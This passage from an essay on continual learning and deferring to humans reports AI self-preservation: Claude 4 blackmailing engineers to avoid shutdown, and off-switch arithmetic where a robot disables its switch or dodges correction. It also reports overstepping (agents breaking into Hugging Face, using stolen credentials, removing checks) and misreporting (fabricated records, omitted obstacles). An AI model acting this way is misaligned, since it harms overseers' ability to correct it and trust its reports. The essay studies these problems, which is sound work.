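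Measuring the change in the weights would be convenient but unreliable. In the example with two weights, the models (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 units apart but behave identically. The training step moves the second model by only about 1 unit, yet its output rises from 1 to 11. A limit of 5 units would forbid the harmless difference and allow the damaging step. Measuring changes in behaviour is more meaningful, but it requires the right tests.

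Another proposal is to keep a log of what a model learned from its users. Staff could use it to find the checkpoints affected by a poisoned batch of feedback, or to investigate how a fault began. Gong and colleagues point out that a newly discovered fault may also have been present in earlier versions, so investigators need old checkpoints to test. Storage wouldn't be much of an obstacle. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so saving one every five hours for a year would take about 245 terabytes. It would be harder to work out which of the many millions of user reactions had caused the fault.

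The essay also suggests separating the parts of a system that learn from the parts that keep it safe. Companies already do something similar when they run a separate classifier to block dangerous answers, since the classifier can stay fixed while the language model learns. This protects against harms the classifier recognises, but it wouldn't stop a model from becoming more flattering. Separation inside the language model is much harder, because the same weights affect both its abilities and its refusals.

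Researchers might be able to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal survive each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine changes. If researchers knew that 50 particular features were responsible for refusals, for example, they could inspect those after every batch and perhaps notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe a fixed network. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that the features involved in refusal interact and partly duplicate one another, so a change in one might affect refusals a great deal or very little.

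The remaining proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model while it is in use instead of approving it once. Regulators would need permanent access to the developer's systems and enough staff to interpret what they saw. Full reviews would also still be slow. If one took four weeks, a model updated every five hours would be 134 checkpoints further on by the end. This delay may be acceptable for a tool that suggests code, because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion. It is much harder to justify for an agent that works alone for days with access to a company's accounts.

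## What is lost when a system stops being uncertain about what people want?

An agent that works alone for days will face choices its user never mentioned. It can guess, ask, or work on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. Which option is best depends partly on how unsure the agent should be about what the user wants. Researchers study this with assistance games, formal models in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine must pursue the goal while learning what it is.

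*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the simple plan that these models were meant to improve on. A developer would infer a reward function from a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. RLHF follows the same order, but infers the reward function from comparisons instead of the internet.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

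In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues compared systems that learn what a person wants before acting with systems that learn while acting. In a reward-learning system, one part estimates what the person wants, and this estimate may spread probability over many reward functions. A second part then acts to maximize expected reward under that estimate, without learning more about what the person wants. An assistance system uses a single policy to both learn and act. It treats the true reward function, θ, as an unknown that influences how the person behaves. Learning about θ is worthwhile only because it leads to better actions later.

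On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the difference using the example of a robot baking a pie for Alice. She is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait until it can ask Alice, and then add the filling. A reward-learning system can't form this plan, because it requires asking a question after the work has begun.

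Suppose the right pie is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each of the three fillings is equally likely. Guessing scores 3.3 on average. Waiting for Alice before starting scores 6 if the late dinner subtracts 4 points. Making the crust first scores 9 if the remaining delay subtracts only 1.

An assistance system also has a reason to ask only questions that matter. A household robot whose sole task was to learn θ might ask what colour Alice would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed, because the answers are part of θ. A robot that also plans its actions can postpone such questions until the answers seem likely to affect what it should do. It can also learn without asking. If Alice starts collecting ingredients, it can infer that she is baking and fetch the mixing bowl. A reward-learning system could watch her bake an entire pie, but could help only the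 next time.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which the machine can only communicate at first and only act afterwards. Shah and colleagues argue that alternating between the two, for example with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem, because neither part takes account of what the other will do. Companies that gather feedback, train a version, release it and start again alternate in much the same way, though their staff can choose what feedback to gather for the next version.

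Treating an inferred reward as final can also make a system useless. In the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah studied robots that learn preferences from how people have left their surroundings. An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people avoid breaking it. But a robot that simply maximised the reward it inferred would leave nearly everything where it was, because the room already scores highly. Shah therefore treated the inference as a starting belief that the robot could revise as it interacted with people.

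The ideal assistance policy takes a great deal of computation because it has to keep a probability for every reward function the person might have and revise them all whenever the person does something. The 2020 paper described how such a policy would behave but left open how to find one.

### Why doubt is a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a machine has a reason to let people turn it off. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off, and switching it off is worth 0.

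Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, while the person knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person's decision | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 3 points more than the next best choice. For a person who always decides correctly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this advantage is

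Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

where P is a probability and E an average, both according to the robot's beliefs. Here it is the smaller of 7 and 3. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

A robot that is certain an action is worth 4 gets 4 whether it acts or waits for a person's approval, so it gains nothing by asking. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the person will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth only 3.6, and the robot does better by disabling its off switch.

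The uncertain robot's reason to wait also depends on the person's decision giving it information about what the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off 30 per cent of the time, regardless of the action's worth, waiting would yield 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

People make mistakes as well. Suppose the robot gives the action probability p of being worth +10, and otherwise −10, while the person makes the wrong decision with probability q. Then

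value of acting = 10 × (2p − 1)

value of waiting = 10 × (p − q)

and waiting is better than acting when q is less than 1 − p. In the example, the robot should leave the decision to the person as long as the person is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

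Later work generalized the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) accounted for people's limited reasoning and the cost of communicating. They again found that a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values.

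Too much doubt, however, makes a robot less useful, because a robot with no idea what the person wants can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that exaggerated doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. A developer therefore can't make an agent both safe and useful just by training it to doubt everything.

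### Why a system might avoid correction

A system may not stay correctable just because it keeps updating its estimate of the reward. Shah warned that a system that maximises its current estimate has an incentive to prevent the updates.

Christiano described a case like this in an essay on Arbital, a site for explanations of AI alignment. A robot has to deliver an item and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user wants it at home and a 40 per cent chance that they want it at the office. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot going to the wrong place, they will say so, and the robot will change course.

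If the robot treats its best guess as its goal, a delivery to the user's home scores 1 and a delivery to the office scores 0. Avoiding the restaurant scores 1, while passing it scores 0.6 on average, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the user will send the robot to the office. The robot should therefore accept a detour that lowers its score by up to 0.4 to avoid being corrected.

The problem remains if the robot averages over the two possibilities and treats today's average as final. Home then counts as 0.6 and the office as 0.4. Avoiding the user scores 0.6, while passing the restaurant scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

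Under reward uncertainty, the robot has a fixed goal of delivering the item wherever the user wants it. It is uncertain where that is, and it takes into account what it will learn on the way. Avoiding the user now scores 0.6, because the robot will be right 60 per cent of the time, while passing the restaurant scores 1. The robot therefore chooses the opposite route from before, although its beliefs are the same.

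Christiano also proposed a simpler remedy. Users would say that they don't want a robot to dodge them, and the robot could learn this just as it learns where they want their parcels. He found this less principled but easier to use in systems that can't calculate probabilities over every possible goal. It is also closer to how chatbots learn to accept correction, since people can directly reward them for it.

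### When the system has learned enough

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game has watched the person for months and is now 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.8, while waiting for a person who is wrong 2 per cent of the time is worth 9.7, so the robot acts without waiting.

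If the robot's confidence is justified, the person benefits, but the robot might be confident and wrong. Imagine a travel assistant whose model of people's preferences includes only price and time. Its user keeps cancelling flights because of their effect on the climate, but the model can't represent that motive, so the assistant treats the cancellations as mistakes. With more data, it becomes more confident in its estimate of how the user trades price against time, and in its conclusion that the user often makes mistakes. When the user tries to switch it off, the assistant interprets that as another mistake.

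The problem can arise before the system has learned much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could learn the action's value from the person's email, it could disable the switch, read the email and act only if the action was good. That would also be worth 7, so the robot would no longer have a reason to leave the switch alone. A system that expects to learn more later may likewise prefer to stay on until then.

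Making the robot permanently uncertain about the goal doesn't help. If nothing the person does could reveal the goal, their decision to press the switch contains no information about it, and the robot has no reason to respect that decision. The robot has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour reveals what they want, but then a capable robot can learn from that behaviour without leaving them in control.

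Changing preferences, the disturbances in Shah's argument, would delay the point at which a system had learned enough, because last year's evidence would be a weaker guide to what people want now. But they wouldn't necessarily preserve the off switch, because a system could keep up with the changes by watching people without letting them stop it.

This objection doesn't change the arithmetic of the off-switch game, but it shows that safety depends on whether the system considers the right range of goals and correctly understands how people act on them, both of which are easy to get wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied people who are still learning what they like, using a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In simulations, an assistant that allowed for this learning improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect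 learner, while one that assumed people already knew their preferences could do worse than no assistant.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do serious harm. It proposes that the assistant instead aim to increase a person's ability to influence what happens over the following steps. Such an assistant needs no estimate of the person's goal, so it can't become overconfident in one. But someone who wants a specific task done, such as the washing-up, may not care much about gaining that influence.

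### An assistance game with real players

Earlier researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. They both gain a point for every correct change to a block and lose a point for every incorrect one.

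A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses these estimates to simulate possible moves, and the network learns to choose the moves the search favours.

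The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people. A program that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. Programs that only planned built much faster than people and were poor at predicting what people would do. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to real players.

The table compares AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, which is the equivalent of training a language model on good answers before RLHF. Both assistants worked with the simulated person.

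| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. The experiment is good evidence that assistance can beat imitation, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare assistance with RLHF, because it is hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

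AssistanceZero's weights did not change during these games. The network had learned in training to treat each of the player's moves as evidence about the goal. In an earlier test with a simulated person, it did just as well when the researchers turned off the search and used the network alone. A frozen network can therefore act on uncertainty about what someone wants and reduce that uncertainty as it works. But it starts each new house with the same initial predictions about the goal. If players adopted a building style that was absent from its training, its early guesses would be poor in every game.

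### Guarantees over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who work together on a series of new tasks. In each round, the person has some preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then get the same reward, which the assistant can see. Over time, they have to work out what each of the person's actions should mean.

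The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of rules, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. One rule gives the person's action for each preference, and the other gives the assistant's response to each action. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical.

Their algorithms guarantee that the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair would earn. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent, assuming that RP and NP, two standard classes of computing problem,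 are different. This limit applies to the worst case, and an algorithm may do much better in particular games.

The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, which fits Shah's concern. However, the changes can't depend on what the assistant does, and the researchers prove fundamental limits for cases where they do. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases like Bob's, in which seeing conspiracy theories made him want more of them. The person also has to follow an algorithm that rarely changes strategy, while the assistant adapts quickly to any change. A chatbot's users follow no such algorithm and seldom reveal their reward, and a frozen chatbot can't apply what it learns from one user to the next.

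### What a frozen chatbot loses

The off-switch argument is about a system that chooses actions by calculating their value. A chatbot doesn't normally work this way, and it doesn't consult its reward model while answering, so freezing the reward model doesn't by itself make the chatbot certain of anything. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and said human feedback could produce a system that behaves like either side of the 2020 comparison.

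What training rewards strongly affects whether a chatbot asks clarifying questions when it should. Suppose half the people who request a summary want a paragraph and half want a page. The right length scores 1 and the wrong length 0, so either guess averages 0.5. A reward model that scores single replies might give only 0.2 to a reply that asks which length the user wants, because that reply contains no summary. But asking would lead to the right length every time, so training that scored the whole conversation would give it 0.9, after deducting 0.1 for the user's trouble.

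Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages questions and hedging because it rewards single replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a system that is uncertain about a reward but can't learn more about it behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. Training on single replies puts a language model in much the same position, because the conversation ends before the user can answer a question.

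Developers can correct this without updating the model during use. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a method, related to direct preference optimization, that trains language models to ask about people's preferences and carry out tasks accordingly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest going further by turning whole conversations into assistance games. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which knew the task, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it, so the assistant would get no reward for fooling the user. A coding assistant judged by hidden tests would have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

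This is still a proposal, and it has familiar weaknesses. The judge would be another imperfect reward that the assistant could learn to exploit. Simulated users may also be too easy to learn from, because *Different Feedback, Different Updates* found their comments much clearer and more useful than those of real people.

Deference in agents also depends on training. If an agent earns reward for finished tasks and receives no penalty for unwanted actions, stopping to ask permission only delays the reward. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures to ask permission appeared in tests before release, so freezing can't have caused them.

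Freezing offers some protection against the problem Shah raised, because a version's weights aren't updated while it is in service, so it has no updates to prevent. A system with lasting goals might still have a reason to influence how its developer trains the next version, but only if it plans far enough ahead to take that version into account. We can't tell from the off-switch game whether any chatbot does.

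A frozen model loses the chance to find out whether its confidence is still justified. Suppose that when an agent is released, 99 per cent of people who tell it to tidy a folder want their old drafts deleted. Deleting unwanted drafts is worth 1, deleting needed ones is worth −5, and asking first subtracts 0.1. Deleting at once is worth 0.94 on average and asking is worth 0.89, so the agent is right not to ask. A year later, many firms have begun to keep drafts for audits, and the share of people who want them deleted has fallen to 80 per cent. Deleting at once is now worth −0.2 on average, while asking is worth 0.7. Any one user can tell the agent to ask first, but it will keep deleting other people's drafts until its developer notices the change and corrects the agent.

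## How much does it matter that correction waits for the next version?

The folder-tidying agent does little harm if its users can restore a deleted draft. Each mistake wastes a few minutes, and the developer can correct the agent in a later version before the lost time adds up to much. If the draft cannot be recovered and an auditor asks for it, a single deletion may do serious harm. Paul Christiano built a theoretical argument on this difference and called the milder case low-stakes alignment.

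### When no single decision matters much

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out a system that can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. If a system in a low-stakes situation started trying to do either, its developers would have time to train the behaviour away before anything irreversible happened.

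Under these conditions, distribution shift is a nuisance rather than a danger. When people start using the system in new ways, it may do badly for a while, but it then trains on the new cases and adapts. Nobody has to predict the difficult cases. The main remaining problem is finding a good reward.

The formal version follows a system through T decisions. U[t](y) is the value people can expect if the system gives output y at step t and behaves well ever after. The largest difference that any single output can make to this value is ρ. The delay k is the number of steps before training on a decision can affect a later one. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always behaved well, within a constant multiple of

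ρ × k × √T

The average shortfall per decision is then at most ρ × k / √T, which shrinks as the number of decisions, T, grows. If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k is 10, the shortfall is at most 0.1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.01 after a million. If k is 100, the bound takes a million decisions to fall to 0.1.

A delay ten times as long therefore requires a hundred times as many decisions for the same guarantee. Going from a five-hour cycle to a 90-day one makes the delay 432 times as long, so it would require about 187,000 times as many decisions. But the formula gives an upper limit on losses, and the real losses could be much smaller.

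To reach this bound, Christiano first splits the total loss into losses from single decisions. If y*[t] is what a well-behaved system would do at step t and y[t] is what the real one does, the loss at that step is

U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])

Because U assumes good behaviour from the next step onwards, these losses add up. If perfect behaviour is worth 100, a first decision that loses 2 leaves 98, and a second that loses 1 leaves 97. Training can then work on each decision separately.

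The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn from each case as it arrives. The result assumes that the training penalty is convex, meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped, with no dips except the lowest one. If a system adjusts its weights slightly after every case, its total loss then grows no faster than √T, so its average loss falls towards zero.

Christiano's argument needs several assumptions besides low stakes, including that developers can compute U exactly. They can't, partly because some decisions take years to show results, so Christiano settles for a system that does as well as a well-behaved one in expectation. The system must also occasionally vary its outputs at random, as Cursor Tab does, to make comparisons possible.

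Another assumption is that training finds good weights. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because they aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice if a well-behaved model is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one. Catastrophic forgetting could also be a problem. Bach and colleagues' models lost many of their refusals while training on harmless tasks, though a system that trained on every request it received would also train on harmful ones.

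When retraining stops at release, a model's losses keep adding up but no longer change its weights. If a frozen model loses an average of 0.01 per decision because its users' needs have changed, it loses 100 over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 over a million, and the average never improves. A new version can correct this after a long delay, but only if the developer trains it on the kind of decisions the old one got wrong. This often doesn't happen for business customers, because OpenAI doesn't train on their conversations by default.

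Even where the argument works, low stakes don't make a system safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. AI could still do enormous damage if people couldn't understand the steps. Retraining wouldn't help, because people would approve changes they had misjudged. The model can adapt to a new situation after it arises, but the reward has to score that situation correctly from the start.

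### Five hours or ninety days

Suppose a fault makes a chatbot give 10,000 bad answers a day. Users will receive about 2,100 of them if the fault is repaired after five hours, and 900,000 if it is repaired after 90 days. If each bad answer wastes one minute, users lose about 35 hours with the five-hour repair and 15,000 hours with the 90-day repair. That lost time matters, though a company might accept it in exchange for a more careful review.

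This assumes that work on the repair starts at once. If the fault goes unnoticed for 30 days, the totals are about 302,000 and 1.2 million. The faster schedule still does better, but by a factor of four instead of 432.

Live training can correct a fault that nobody at the company has noticed, but only if the reward penalises it. It did not correct Composer's unnecessary questions because the reward did not penalise them.

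Some faults are very hard to see. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that automatic monitors can miss misbehaviour. Changes in users and tasks also make it hard to tell whether one model behaves worse than another. In one case inside the company, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them.

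Monitoring may also be getting harder. Developers often check an agent by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 model much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

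Once researchers can describe and measure a fault, repairing it can be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. This suggests that review and release account for most of the delay in correcting a fault that has a good test, though a fault without one must first be found.

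### When one act is too many

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 using stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns for safety*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced it. Retraining the model that afternoon might have prevented a second break-in but could not have undone the first. Later that month, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations.

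In Christiano's formula, such acts make ρ very large. If one act can do as much harm as a million ordinary mistakes, the bound grows by a factor of a million and no longer offers any reassurance over a realistic period.

Feedback also arrives too late. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, would cause its first after 100 days on average. Until then, developers have no example to train on, whether their update loop takes five hours or 90 days, unless lesser failures give some warning.

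Developers can look for those warnings before release. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to alter tasks and surroundings until a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. These failures happened under observation, so OpenAI could build tests from them and train against them.

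The people who deploy an agent can also lower the stakes. A firm that keeps backups can restore a deleted file, and a spending limit caps the loss from a mistaken purchase. Whether Christiano's assumption holds depends on the situation a system works in as much as on the system itself, so the same model might be low-stakes in a code editor and high-stakes with access to a bank account.

### What changes after release

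Waiting for the next version matters mainly because circumstances keep changing after a release. *Position*, the June 2026 paper that argued for continual learning, gives four reasons for this. A system's own actions change what it meets later, as when a recommendation program alters its users' tastes. The surroundings also change independently of the system, through seasons, wear or new market conditions. Goals change when companies, regulators or users want something different. And a complicated world keeps producing situations that no finite training could include, some of them rare disasters that the system may treat as impossible.

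The ride-hailing company Lyft is one of the paper's main examples. Every time Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver moves, which changes which matches are possible next. In 2021 Lyft began using a matching program that learned from live results. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Before introducing the program everywhere, Lyft alternated between matching policies in live service and compared the results.

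The program had a clear measure of success, and more training on that measure is a good response to changes in traffic or demand. It is less clearly a remedy for the other kinds of change. If a system has changed what its users want, updating on their new reactions may reward the system for changing them, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. If the goal itself has changed, which is the kind of change Shah worried about most, someone has to change the reward.

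*Position* restricts its claim to "measurable deployment", where the system is too limited to behave perfectly and keeps receiving a reward that developers can trust. A program that has completely solved checkers doesn't qualify, because it has nothing left to learn. The paper counts clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, but Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts gives good reason to doubt this for chatbots.

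*Position* also considers the objection that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them periodically. It agrees that this can count as continual learning, but argues that people then decide when and how the system changes, so the system is limited by what they know. This is a fair complaint about a system that controls a robot's joints, but if a system is supposed to follow people's wishes, their involvement may be a good thing, since they can notice that the reward is wrong.

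Others might say that fixed systems are safer because developers can test them thoroughly. The paper correctly replies that a fixed system either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and that both have risks, but this doesn't show that continual updating is safer. A frozen chatbot may give outdated tax advice, but one that keeps learning may pick up a new fault along with the new rules.

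Good training before release may also prepare a system for most of what it encounters. *Position* argues that such training is useful early on, but that its value is limited to the range of conditions it covered. Recent experiments with language models suggest that this range can be surprisingly wide, although the results depend heavily on the kind of training.

### How far training before release carries over

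In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That training had been sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat, but it did not prepare the models to act as agents that read email and used tools.

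The researchers think that in situations the training had not covered, a model fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name.

They first tried training on scenarios like those in the tests. About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do the wrong thing cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

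The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1 per cent, about the same as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit. It had applied what it learned from discussing other people's decisions to its own actions.

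But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports similar effects from another method. Researchers added a small number of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception outside that subject. Later harmful training eroded the traits less easily, which would be useful in a model that kept learning from its users.

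Yet in December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the good results came from carefully chosen material on particular tests, and Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out in practice. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fails to carry over. After training on scenarios like the blackmail tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

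One reason for the difference is that models can learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models on different documents, then gave both the same training on which cheeses to prefer. One model's documents explained the cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other's explained them by affordability. After the cheese training, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion.

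The same method reduced the rate of harmful behaviour among agents facing a shutdown from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*. The researchers studied only this kind of misbehaviour and did not test whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues did find that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking when the rewards encourage it.

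Better training before release can therefore reduce the number of faults that must wait for a new version, but it can't supply information that doesn't exist yet. An agent with good general principles might request confirmation before deleting anything valuable, which would protect some of the firms that had started keeping drafts for audits. It would still have no information about the change in their habits or about which drafts they now needed.

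### Release intervals and quicker repairs

Most providers of language models release new ones every few months, according to *Position*. Meta's characters got a new version about every five weeks. Anthropic took longer to fix Claude's blackmail. It found the fault while assessing the Claude 4 models, which it released in May 2025. Sonnet 4.5 got a narrower fix, and Anthropic applied the broader training methods to every model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, which came out in November, about six months after Claude 4.

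Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January to improve security and alignment first. This lengthens the wait for corrections that depend on that training, but it needn't hold up those that require only new post-training.

A new version that corrects an old fault may also bring new ones. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts that OpenAI had also found them easier to talk into harmful answers and had adjusted what they refused in response.

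Developers can respond to a problem before new weights are ready. They can rewrite the system prompt within hours, block some requests or answers with a filter, take away a tool, or require a person's approval for certain actions. They can also restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Taking away a tool or requiring approval is especially useful against high-stakes failures, because it can prevent an action even when the model would still choose it.

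For a common fault, a quick repair can prevent most of the bad answers that users would otherwise get before the next version. If a model gives 10,000 bad answers a day and the company adds a filter after one day that stops 80 per cent of them, the total after 90 days is 188,000 instead of 900,000. But the filter will also block some good answers. If the service gives 50 million good answers a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it blocks 50,000 good answers a day to stop 8,000 bad ones. A company would probably accept that to stop instructions on making weapons, but not to stop flattery.

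A filter can also keep developers from getting the evidence they need for a lasting repair. OpenAI points out that when safeguards block an action, staff learn less about what the model would have done otherwise. If the filter stops an agent at the first forbidden step, developers can't tell from the record whether the agent would have gone on to ask for permission or tried to conceal what it had done.

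## Can memory and conversation stand in for updating the model?

Users can correct an agent's behavior for themselves without waiting for a filter or a new version. If a folder-tidying agent deletes an old draft, its user can tell it to keep drafts because the auditors ask for them, and the agent will probably leave the remaining drafts alone. Its weights haven't changed, but the instruction is now in its context window, the text it can process at once.

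### Where a correction goes

The instruction about drafts can also carry over to later conversations, always as text put back into the context window. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several ways to do this. The user can write the rule into custom instructions, a standing note on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. ChatGPT can store the rule as a saved memory, or a background process can pick it out of old chats and add it to a summary. A firm can put the rule in a records policy that its agents retrieve when needed, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

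| Where the correction is | How long it lasts | Who benefits | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the conversation ends | That user | Start a new one |
| Custom instructions | Until the user edits them | That user | Edit them |
| Saved memory | Until the user deletes it, even if the original chat has gone | That user | Delete both the memory and the chat |
| Summary of past chats | Changes as ChatGPT updates it | That user | Correct the summary or delete its sources |
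| The firm's policy | Until the firm changes it | Everyone whose agent looks it up | Replace the document |

One remark can end up in several of these places, so removing it may take several steps. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" makes a memory less likely to come up but does not delete its source. Deleting a chat with Claude likewise does not remove the memories Claude made from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, but the user can edit or delete memories individually or erase them all. Each project has its own memory. If the owner of a company account turns memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organisation.

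If OpenAI is allowed to train on a user's chats, it may also train on what ChatGPT has remembered. A remembered correction could then help shape the next version, and the user would have no setting to remove it from the weights.

### The case that this is enough

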